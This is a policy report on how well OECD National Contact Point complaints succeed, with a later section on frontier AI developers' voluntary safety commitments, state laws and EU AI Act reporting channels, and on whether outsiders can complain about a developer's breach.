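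Shein was in a worse position than Meta in one respect, because it had no home NCP to which France might have passed the complaint, and the French office was willing to publish a finding against it. The complaints also differed in that Shein's conduct was continuing and much of it was visible to French shoppers, while Facebook's was in the past and in a country at war. The choice of office therefore explains only part of the difference in outcome, but complainants can try to influence that choice before they file by gathering evidence of what the company does in the country whose NCP they want.

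## How often complaints bring results, and what explains the difference

NCPs closed 56 complaints in 2025, according to the OECD. Seven ended in an agreement between the parties and another seven in a finding against the company, or about one in eight each. The OECD more often quotes the share of mediations that end in agreement, while OECD Watch prefers to count how many complaints bring the complainants some kind of remedy. Much of the disagreement about whether the system works comes from these different ways of counting.

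### The 56 complaints closed in 2025

| What happened | Complaints | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| NCP rejected the complaint at the initial assessment | 26 | 46% |
| NCP accepted it | 30 | 54% |
| Accepted, and the parties went to mediation | about 12 | 21% |
| Accepted, and ended in an agreement | 7 | 13% |
| Accepted, and ended in a finding against the company | 7 | 13% |
| Accepted, and ended in neither | 16 | 29% |

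In the last group, where the parties had not agreed, NCPs made recommendations in 96% of their final statements, which works out at 22 of 23.

The OECD reports that 25% of mediations led to agreement, which is about three out of 12, but it also reports seven agreements. The extra four can't come from complaints that NCPs had closed in earlier years, because the OECD's other percentages imply 23 accepted complaints without an agreement, and 23 plus seven makes 30. The parties in those four cases most likely settled without formal mediation, either with other help from the NCP or on their own.

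In 2024, seven complaints ended in agreement, but only four of those agreements are known to have come from mediation, according to the OECD's annual report for that year, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*. The parties reached two of the others outside the NCP process. The OECD may therefore give NCPs too much credit when it says they "facilitated" seven agreements in 2025.

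### Why the success rate of mediation fell

The share of mediations that ended in agreement fell from 73% in 2023 (eight of 11) to 57% in 2024 (four of seven) and 25% in 2025 (about three of 12). With so few mediations, this is weak evidence of a real decline. The 2024 figure also leaves out cases where the OECD did not know whether mediation had taken place.

More companies were also agreeing to mediate. NCPs mediated in 40% of accepted complaints in 2025, up from 32% the year before. The company's refusal to mediate accounted for 39% of the cases without agreement, down from 59% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. Companies that would once have refused are probably harder to reach an agreement with, so more mediation should bring a lower success rate.

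The share of accepted complaints that ended in agreement was the same in 2024 and 2025. In each year, NCPs closed 30 complaints that they had accepted, and seven of those ended in agreement.

The share of closed complaints that end in agreement has also been fairly flat over the longer record. In 2018, 11 of 34 closed complaints reached mediation and four of these ended in agreement, according to OECD Watch figures in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds only two OECD Natl Contact Point cases brought by NGOs*. That is 36% of mediations and 12% of closed complaints (OECD Watch gave 9%, which does not match its own numbers). The share was 13% in both 2024 and 2025. It was 18% in 2023, with eight mediated agreements, so that seems to have been an unusually good year.

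### Who gets past the initial assessment

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 from 2020. The number of NCPs that received at least one rose from 17 to 32, although five NCPs received just over half of the complaints. Most of the increase came from individuals, who filed 71% of the new complaints, compared with 23% in 2024. The number from NGOs and trade unions did not change much.

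NCPs reject complaints from individuals far more often than those from NGOs or trade unions. Among the complaints closed in 2025, they accepted 12 of the 14 from NGOs (86%) and five of the eight from trade unions (63%), but only 11 of the 28 from individuals (39%). The union rate is not very informative because it rests on so few complaints, and in 2024 NCPs accepted all 11 union complaints.

The OECD suggests that individuals may have trouble building a viable case and may not understand what an NCP can do. Their topics don't seem to be the main problem, because individuals complained about much the same issues, industries and countries as other complainants. However, NCPs have asked for training on individual labour disputes, and the Dutch NCP rejected one of the later complaints about Heineken's Congolese brewery because it was such a dispute. NCPs have also asked for help with AI-generated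 complaints.

As NCPs work through the 2025 complaints, their overall acceptance rate will probably fall further, even if they don't become stricter. For an NGO with a well-documented complaint, the acceptance rate for NGO complaints is a better guide than the overall rate.

### What counts as success

OECD Watch's *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015) reviewed the first 15 years of the complaint procedure. Bhatt and Türkelli's *OECD National Contact Points as Sites of Effective Remedy* (2021), a review of the evidence on NCPs, gives the results for 250 complaints from that period. Only 14% brought any beneficial result. Complaints led to an acknowledgement of wrongdoing in 8% of cases and to a better company policy or procedure in 8%, with some leading to both. Conditions improved directly for the complainants in three cases, or 1%.

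That last figure is closest to what most people would mean by remedy, but OECD Watch's definition is much broader. It includes an NCP's acknowledgement that a company breached the Guidelines and a company's commitment to change its policies, as well as compensation and changes in practice. Under this definition, the drivers who complained about Uber obtained a form of remedy when the Dutch NCP published its finding, whether or not Uber changes anything. The OECD would record the same case as ending without agreement.

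The two organisations also count different complaints. OECD Watch's yearly reviews cover those from communities and NGOs, while the OECD also counts those from trade unions and individuals. For 2023, OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023* reports three agreements that NCPs facilitated, while the OECD reports eight reached through mediation. The figures are consistent if unions and individuals reached the other five.

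| Period | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | Any beneficial result | 14% of 250 complaints |
| 2000–2015 | Direct improvement for the complainants | 3 of 250 complaints (1%) |
| 2018 | Some form of remedy | 2 of 12 NGO and community complaints (17%) |
| 2022 | An agreement | 1 of 23 NGO and community complaints (4%) |
| 2025 | Any agreement | 7 of 56 closed complaints (13%) |
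| 2025 | An agreement after mediation | about 3 of 12 mediations (25%) |

The 2022 figure is from OECD Watch's *Examining outcomes of complaints concluded in 2022*, which called that year disappointing. Results recovered somewhat afterwards. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* counts three agreements reached through NCPs and a fourth reached outside the procedure. It argues that the good results come from a small minority of NCPs, while most give neither side a real incentive to take part.

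There are few independent studies, and they don't provide a better count. Bhatt and Türkelli took their evidence from the literature and from a 2019 workshop where people on all sides of the Heineken case discussed it. They conclude that success depends heavily on the context, the particular NCP and a fortunate combination of outside factors. This is plausible, but a workshop about one famous success can't show how often complaints fail under the same conditions. They also cite a UN human rights office review of more than 431 events, allegations and disputes. It found that state bodies of this kind often offer no accessible or realistic route to a remedy.

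### Agreements that pay nobody, and one that broke down

Agreements vary widely in how much they help the people harmed, but the OECD counts them all the same way. In 2024 the Swiss NCP mediated between an international union federation and the bank Lombard Odier, an investor in a hotel operator that the federation accused of dismissing strikers and having them jailed. The two sides agreed on a joint commitment to human rights, and the bank said it would help bring other investors together to press the operator on labour rights. This may be about as much as one investor can offer, but it does not compensate the dismissed workers.

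The complaint about Telenor's exit from Myanmar shows how an agreement can break down. In July 2021 SOMO, the Dutch research organisation that had advised Heineken's former workers, complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. Telenor was selling its Myanmar subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company whose owners, according to the complaint, had done business in authoritarian countries and faced unresolved allegations of corruption and terrorist financing. The complainants said that Telenor had failed to examine the risks of the sale properly, consult the people affected or disclose enough about the sale.

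Mediation produced a memorandum of understanding. The parties agreed to an independent study of Myanmar's information and communications technology, and to explore how to set up a digital security relief mechanism for people in Myanmar whose digital footprint puts them at risk. They then disagreed, particularly over the mechanism, and a further mediation session never took place.

The NCP returned to the remaining issues and found on 11 December 2025 that Telenor had not carried out sufficient ongoing due diligence and should take an active part in remedy. It recommended that the company keep working on the relief mechanism, including with financial support. More than four years after the complaint, the mechanism still did not exist. This was probably due in part to the memorandum, which was only an agreement to explore a mechanism and left the hardest question, who would pay for what, until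 later.

Few NCPs try to prevent this. OECD Watch's *Guiding role of NCP* evaluates 51 NCPs and finds that only two steer mediation so that agreements further the Guidelines and address past harm.

### Delays and missing follow-up

The complaints that NCPs concluded in 2025 took 883 days on average, or about 29 months. This was six months faster than in 2024 and the shortest average in four years, but still about twice the recommended time. Two cases took longer than 66 months. The NCP responsible for one of them blamed the delay on coordination, fact-finding, the many documents that needed translation, and its other work.

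The improvement may not last, because NCPs received 64 more complaints in 2025 than they closed. They can reject weak complaints from individuals fairly quickly, but they still have to read each one and publish a reasoned decision.

It is harder to say what companies do afterwards. NCPs planned to follow up 16 cases in 2025 but followed up only six. In two of those, the company had carried out all the recommendations, and in another two it had carried out none. In the remaining two, the NCP reported both sides' views without drawing a conclusion. More companies may have complied fully, but a company that ignores its recommendations has a fair chance of never being checked.

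### China Gold and the cost of refusing

In January 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee, an NGO, complained to Canada's National Contact Point (NCP) about China Gold International Resources, a mining company headquartered in Canada. The committee acted for communities affected by the company's copper mine in Tibet's Gyama Valley, according to the NCP's *Final Statement on the Request for Review*. Bhatt and Türkelli say the complaint concerned the deaths of 83 miners. It also raised environmental, employment and disclosure issues, according to the OECD's *Gold mining in China's Tibet Autonomous Region*.

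China Gold did not respond to the complaint or to the NCP's offer of good offices. In its final statement of April 2015, the NCP said the government would take this refusal into account (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OECD Natl. Contact Point's final statement*). The complainants understood this to mean that China Gold would lose Canadian trade support, according to the Centre's *Canada Tibet Committee commentary on final statement*.

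The company incurred this penalty for its silence, and the NCP did not need to prove what had happened at the mine. Accounts differ on how far the NCP went in judging the company's conduct. Bhatt and Türkelli say it concluded that China Gold was not operating in line with the Guidelines. In its summary, the Canada Tibet Committee says only that the NCP considered the issues partially substantiated and worth examining further.

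A penalty like this only hurts a company that wants the government's help, and it does nothing directly for the people who complained. But it gives a company like Gamma, which lost little by staying silent, more reason to respond.

Canada has since kept the rule. If a company does not take part, or does so in bad faith, the NCP can recommend that it lose all help from the Trade Commissioner Service, which assists exporters, as well as future support from two other state bodies, including Export Development Canada. The OECD's *Promoting Responsible Business Conduct through Trade and Investment* describes similar links elsewhere:

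- Germany's NCP tells the officials responsible for trade and investment support when it has concluded a complaint. They consider whether the company took part constructively when they grant support or choose participants for trade missions.
- Morocco's NCP regularly tells the officials who review eligibility for support which companies are involved in complaints.

The Dutch NCP also works with its country's export credit agency to give companies an incentive to behave more responsibly, according to the OECD.

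In 2025, 17% of NCPs, or about nine offices, passed such information to officials. The share rises to about a quarter excluding the 15 NCPs that had never received a complaint and so had nothing to pass on. An official who learns of a complaint also won't necessarily withdraw support. Bhatt and Türkelli doubt that governments will always follow an NCP's recommendation, since that may depend on how powerful the company is.

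### What the better outcomes have in common

The best result among the complaints in the preceding sections was Heineken's payment to its former workers. The second best was Mitr Phol's payment to the Cambodian families, although the finding against Bonsucro probably played only a small part in it. In both cases, the victims were a known group, and money could at least partly compensate them for their losses. Both companies also faced pressure from outside the complaint process, Heineken from press coverage and Mitr Phol from a lawsuit and large customers.

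Publicity mattered in another well-known success. After a complaint to the UK NCP, the British oil company SOCO agreed to stop operating in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It would return only if UNESCO and the Congolese government confirmed that drilling was compatible with the park's world heritage status. Bhatt and Türkelli call this the first time that a company agreed to stop operating after an NCP procedure. They also point to an award-winning documentary about the park and a WWF campaign that made shareholders reconsider their investment. OECD Watch's *NCP Indicators* (2024), its criteria for judging NCPs, treats campaigning during a complaint as legitimate, as long as complainants don't reveal confidential information or misrepresent the issues.

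But the Rohingya refugees' complaint against Facebook had most of these features too. The refugees were an identifiable group with a modest, precise request and plenty of public support, yet they have so far received nothing. A clear claim and good publicity evidently help, but they can't make a company pay if it denies that it owes a remedy.

### Staff

In 2025 the 52 NCPs had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, ten more than in 2024. The average was 1.79 per NCP, but the best-staffed office had seven and the smallest had 0.1, or half a day a week. About 38% had the equivalent of one full-time post or less. Half of the NCPs had staff join or leave during the year, and a quarter of their staff were new to the job.

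Staffing partly explains which NCPs publish findings. The British, Dutch and French offices, which made the findings against Bonsucro, Uber and Shein respectively, each have more than three posts. Norway's, which found against Telenor, has between two and three. An official who spends half a day a week on the job could hardly examine documents and interview parties over several years.

Beyond that, staffing is only loosely connected to results. Portugal also has more than three posts, but by 2024 its NCP had not received a complaint for over ten years. The Swiss NCP, which has no more than two posts, mediated the Lombard Odier agreement. The Dutch NCP is well staffed but slow, partly because complainants like to use it. More staff would probably shorten the wait at busy offices, but it is much less clear that they would persuade more companies to settle.

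### Independence and findings

Critics often blame poor results on NCPs housed in trade or investment ministries. Complaints about the steelmaker POSCO give this view some support. Campaigners accused POSCO of damaging the environment and taking people's land for a project in Orissa, India. They complained in South Korea about the company and in the Netherlands and Norway about pension funds that had invested in it.

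According to Bhatt and Türkelli, the South Korean NCP rejected the complaint, saying that Indian courts should decide whether the project was lawful. The Dutch and Norwegian NCPs accepted the complaints they received, and the Dutch funds promised to use their leverage on POSCO. Complainants therefore did worst at the NCP in the company's own country, as the critics would predict. But the Norwegian complaint also failed to bring a remedy, because the fund manager, though owned by the Norwegian state, refused to engage with the NCP.

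An NCP doesn't need to be independent to make a critical finding either. The British NCP is part of a government department, and it ruled against both Gamma and Bonsucro.

The effect of findings on negotiations is even harder to measure. If companies feared findings, we would expect them to refuse mediation less often at NCPs that issue them. Findings and mediation both increased in 2025, which is consistent with this, but the increase in findings is uncertain. The OECD now says that NCPs made findings in 12% of cases without agreement in 2024 and 30% in 2025, but its report for 2024 put that year's figure at 22%. Only seven NCPs issued any findings in three years, and these tend to be the better-staffed offices, which experienced complainants also prefer. The whole network produces only about seven agreements a year, too few to separate the effects of findings, staffing and complainants'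 experience statistically.

The company's willingness to mediate is the one factor that clearly matters. Companies declined to mediate in about nine of the 23 complaints that NCPs concluded without agreement in 2025. Government penalties could help because they target this refusal, but Canada and Germany have not shown that their rules lead to more agreements.

### How NCPs review one another

Governments mainly use peer review to raise weak NCPs to the standard of the better ones. Officials from other NCPs visit for two or three days, interview the staff and people from business, unions and NGOs, and publish recommendations. The reviewed NCP reports back a year later. Each NCP will now go through this every seven years.

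Reviewed NCPs do act on much of the advice. Eight NCPs reported in 2025 on 68 recommendations from the previous year. They had fully carried out 36 and partly carried out 25. They struggled most with recommendations for structural change and more resources, because an NCP can't set its own budget.

In the review of the Dutch NCP, led by colleagues from Denmark and Lithuania, stakeholders praised the office's independence. The reviewers recommended clearer expectations, better document management and set timelines for mediation, and the NCP's chair, Rutger Goethart, accepted that timeliness was a key challenge. These suggestions are sensible, but a review of this kind mostly examines how an office works and what people think of it, so it doesn't show whether complainants ended up better off.

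Outside pressure has sometimes achieved more. In 2014 two NGOs complained to the Australian NCP about the security company G4S's conduct at the detention centre for asylum seekers on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. After the NCP dismissed the complaint, OECD Watch took the matter to the OECD's Investment Committee, which found that the NCP had not acted transparently or predictably. Australia then appointed an independent examiner for complaints, according to Bhatt and Türkelli. The Committee could not re-examine G4S's conduct, so the reform mainly benefited later complainants.

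### The case for dialogue, and the critics' reply

Defenders of the system say its lack of coercive power is why it works. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse, in *The National Contact Point is a success story* (2026), argues that companies and complainants use the Swiss NCP because it offers a protected space to talk, without sanctions, and cites a favourable peer review from June 2026. The federation has an interest in this argument, as it was opposing a government proposal for a Swiss supervisory authority with the power to punish companies. But the argument still deserves an answer, because some participants in the workshop on the Heineken case also worried that threats of sanctions would keep companies away.

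In *The business case for engaging with the National Contact Points*, the OECD makes the more practical argument that a company that takes part can settle a dispute before it becomes expensive, improve its due diligence and repair its relationship with the people affected. The OECD says that NCPs have a good record when both sides engage in good faith. In 2025, however, seven complaints ended in agreement and seven failed even though both sides had engaged.

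The procedure is cheap for governments, and complainants pay no filing fee. But complainants may have to pay for travel, translation and advice. Bhatt and Türkelli say these costs can make a complaint prohibitively expensive for people far from the NCP, and propose an independent trust fund for each NCP to cover them.

Critics reply that dialogue can't help when the company stays away, as many still do. Accountability Counsel, which supports communities in such complaints, and OECD Watch want every NCP to issue findings. They also want governments to recognise that NCPs exist primarily to give victims access to remedy, though the Guidelines do not say this. Bhatt and Türkelli point out that NCPs got their reputation as a source of remedy partly from the UN's principles on business and human rights, which list them among the places where victims can seek it. A complainant may therefore expect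 compensation from officials who see their job as bringing people together to talk.

The critics have the better argument on sanctions, at least for companies that refuse to take part in talks. Staying away would trigger the penalty, so a company couldn't avoid it that way. The Canadian and German rules also leave a company free to defend itself in the talks and to reject a settlement. But a penalty for an adverse finding could make companies more guarded in the talks, although it would also give them a reason to settle.

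OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* argues that voluntary standards alone do not drive companies to act responsibly, so governments need binding rules. The NCPs' results don't prove that binding rules would do better, and the victims in many of these cases turned to an NCP because the courts were closed to them or too slow.

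## What frontier AI developers have promised and where a breach can be reported

Frontier AI developers have made safety promises to the White House in 2023, to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the public in their own safety frameworks. Several also report on their practices to the OECD under a G7 scheme. None of these promises sets up an office where an outsider can complain about a breach. California and the European Union have since turned some of the promises into legal duties, but most outsiders still can't file a complaint about the duties that matter most for safety.

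### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

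The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish a report on every significant new model. In the July text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

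Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as an Associated Press story noted on the day of the announcement (PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023)). The closest thing to a channel for outsiders was a promise to offer bounties or prizes for disclosing weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors". This helps researchers report flaws in a model, but not a company's failure to do the testing it had promised.

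### How well the companies kept them

There was no official check on whether companies kept the commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did their own in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to wording in the original text. They scored all 16 companies on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

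The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on securing model weights. The average score is 17% in the study's abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which is counted as zero in the lower average and given full marks in the higher one. Both averages are low, but a company could protect its weights well and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

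High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically.

The wording also led to disagreements about compliance. Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled. The researchers also disagreed with some companies' accounts of their own compliance. Meta considered that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, while the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. An NCP could hear both sides of such a disagreement and say what the standard requires, but without one, the company and its critics could each keep their own interpretation.

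Wang and colleagues conclude that a central design flaw was the lack of any mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They recommend more precise wording, commitments suited to each kind of company, and evidence that the public can verify, such as a company report six months after signing. These changes would have made their own assessment easier, but there would still be nobody to ask a company follow-up questions about its report.

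### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached 20 by February 2025.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

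These commitments deal with accountability more directly than the White House ones. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, companies should:

- develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", with people and resources assigned to them;
- be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society;
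- share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate";
- explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the company's risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by explaining that outsiders play no part. Governments may receive information, but the commitments do not require them to check it or to hear anyone who disputes it.

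The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to verify. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Even this count leaves some room for argument, because people can disagree about what qualifies as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier list by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted neither as the kind of framework the commitments call for. That seems right for IBM, since the commitments ask for a framework focused on severe risks, but a company that wanted to contest such a judgement would have had nowhere to do so.

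### A dispute over testing before release

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major AI developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Three of the four seemed to have broken that promise by late April 2024, when Politico reported that they had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the magazine asked the press office of the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, and when the department would push for mandatory ones. The department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves" and called the new commitments a historic first.

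This did not address the missing access. An NCP would at least have had to ask the companies for their side and publish a statement, even if it rejected the complaint. It might have found that the companies had agreed to less than the critics believed, or that the talks over access were still under way. The ministry also had a reason to avoid a public quarrel, because it was relying on the same companies to sign the next set of promises.

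### The companies' own safety frameworks

The frontier safety frameworks contain the most detailed promises, but much of their wording is too vague to support a complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

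These scores depend on a demanding standard, which the SaferAI team took from an earlier paper that some of its members co-wrote. They measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. The finding more useful to a would-be complainant is that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly be in breach for not pausing. Some have also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

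Few companies provide for independent checks. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes further than most. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the official responsible for the policy, at least one recipient will be a member of the board. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report, and update the board every quarter. About once a year it will also pay an outside reviewer to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

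The policy's governance rules give outsiders no equivalent way to report a breach. They also let Anthropic decide whether to tell the public about one. Even when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company "may provide public notice".

Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures. In October 2024 it disclosed, to its credit, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk, then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic had therefore written the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and changed the rule itself. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because weak testing can make a dangerous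 model look safe.

The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026, while complaints to NCPs take more than two years on average. An office hearing complaints about a framework would therefore have to judge conduct by a version the company had probably replaced several times. Anthropic's published change log would make this manageable, but Stelling and colleagues found that observers can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company keeps no such log.

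### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies take part by describing how they manage risk, not by signing the code as they signed the White House commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all taken part.

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the responses. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), it found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks. The analysis is based on the companies' own responses, so it can compare what they say they do but can't establish whether they do it.

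NCPs can't hear complaints under the Hiroshima code, although the OECD oversees both schemes. Someone who believes a company's response is false would have to show that the conduct also falls short of the Guidelines.

### California and New York

California has made the frameworks partly enforceable. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company would presumably be harder to fine if its framework mostly lists what it "may consider" doing, so the law could encourage vaguer promises.

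Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines, but the public can report critical safety incidents. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires the California Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism for both developers and the public. Developers must report these incidents, normally within 15 days. Such incidents are grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so a missing safety report or a skipped evaluation would not normally qualify.

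SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. California's attorney general will introduce a whistleblower channel in line with the law, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws face federal opposition. President Trump also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

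### Europe's three routes

The European Union has done the most to give people somewhere to report breaches. Articles 53 to 55 of its legally binding AI Act set out the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must have a copyright policy and, with some exceptions for open-source models, technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These last duties overlap heavily with the promises made in Seoul.

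The European Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Three reporting routes now lead to the AI Office:

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
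| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies whose AI systems build on a general-purpose model | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Violations by providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

The first route depends on the difference between a model and a system. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the software underneath it that other products may also use. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. A user could therefore complain to the AI Office that a developer's own chatbot does not tell people they are talking to an AI. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* expressly excludes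 Articles 53 to 55, so the user could not use it to complain that the developer had released the underlying model without properly evaluating its dangers.

The second route does cover those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a company to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and to give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. Such companies know the model better than most outsiders, but they depend on its supplier. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, yet the supplier can obtain access to the file to defend itself, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A small firm may well hesitate to accuse the company whose model runs its product. It seems more likely to complain about missing documentation, which costs it money directly, than about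 a poor assessment of biological weapons risk.

The third route, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, opened in November 2025, before the other two. It lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Contractors and shareholders can use it as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI, which gave some advice on the channel's policies, says the AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six at most.

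People outside the EU can also use the tool, which matters because many frontier developers are American. But an employee in California would not get the EU's legal protection against retaliation, which began covering reports of AI Act breaches only in August 2026. That employee would have to rely on anonymity or whatever protection American law offers.

### Who is left out

An independent researcher who doesn't work with a developer and sells no product built on its model could not use any of the three routes, even with good evidence that the developer released a powerful model without the risk assessment the AI Act requires. Neither could a human rights group, a trade union acting from outside the company or a person the model has harmed. Complainants of these kinds brought the cases against Gamma, Uber and Facebook.

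They have a few indirect options. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the AI Act, argued before enforcement began that Article 85 might allow anyone to complain to a national authority about a model. The authority could then ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority's own work required it. The Commission has since stopped accepting such complaints through its own tool, but that does not settle whether a national authority may accept them. The institute says its reading still needs to be confirmed in practice.

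A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the office must decide within two weeks whether to act. An outsider could try to persuade the experts to send one, but this is much weaker than a right to complain and receive a reasoned answer.

Advocacy groups might also qualify as downstream providers by offering their own product. The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, and the definition sets no minimum size in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. A group that ran a public chatbot on a developer's model could argue that it qualifies, although the Commission might see this as a way around the rule.

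The limits on who can complain matter because the Commission has powers that NCPs lack. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers without a complaint, so an outsider's evidence may still reach it informally or through the press. But unlike an NCP, it does not have to give that outsider a reasoned decision.

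## Filing a complaint against a frontier AI developer under the existing Guidelines

People who can't use the EU's reporting channels can complain about a frontier AI developer to an NCP. The 2023 Guidelines cover AI, anyone with an interest in the matter can file, and the company doesn't need to have signed any safety commitment. A complaint about something that has already happened fits the procedure fairly well. If a developer has broken its own safety framework but nobody has been harmed, the complainant would probably do best to focus on what the developer told the public.

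Nobody seems to have filed a complaint about a frontier AI model so far, and no NCP appears to have published a decision on one. The OECD counts 13 complaints against information and communication companies in 2025, but that sector also includes telecoms, publishing and broadcasting. The Rohingya refugees' complaint is against Meta, which also develops AI models, but it concerns Facebook. The Australian NCP announces its decisions online, and its *News and events* page lists no AI developer among the companies in its 2026 cases. A complaint could still be pending somewhere, because NCPs don't have to announce the ones they accept.

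### What the Guidelines ask of AI developers

Several parts of the Guidelines could apply. According to the OECD's summary of the technology provisions, companies should carry out due diligence on the actual and potential harm from their innovations, and developers of new technology should anticipate the problems it raises. The human rights chapter would cover, for example, a model that helps a government track down protesters. Under the consumer chapter, companies should give accurate and verifiable information, including on safe use, and avoid misleading claims and omissions. The disclosure chapter deals with what companies publish about themselves.

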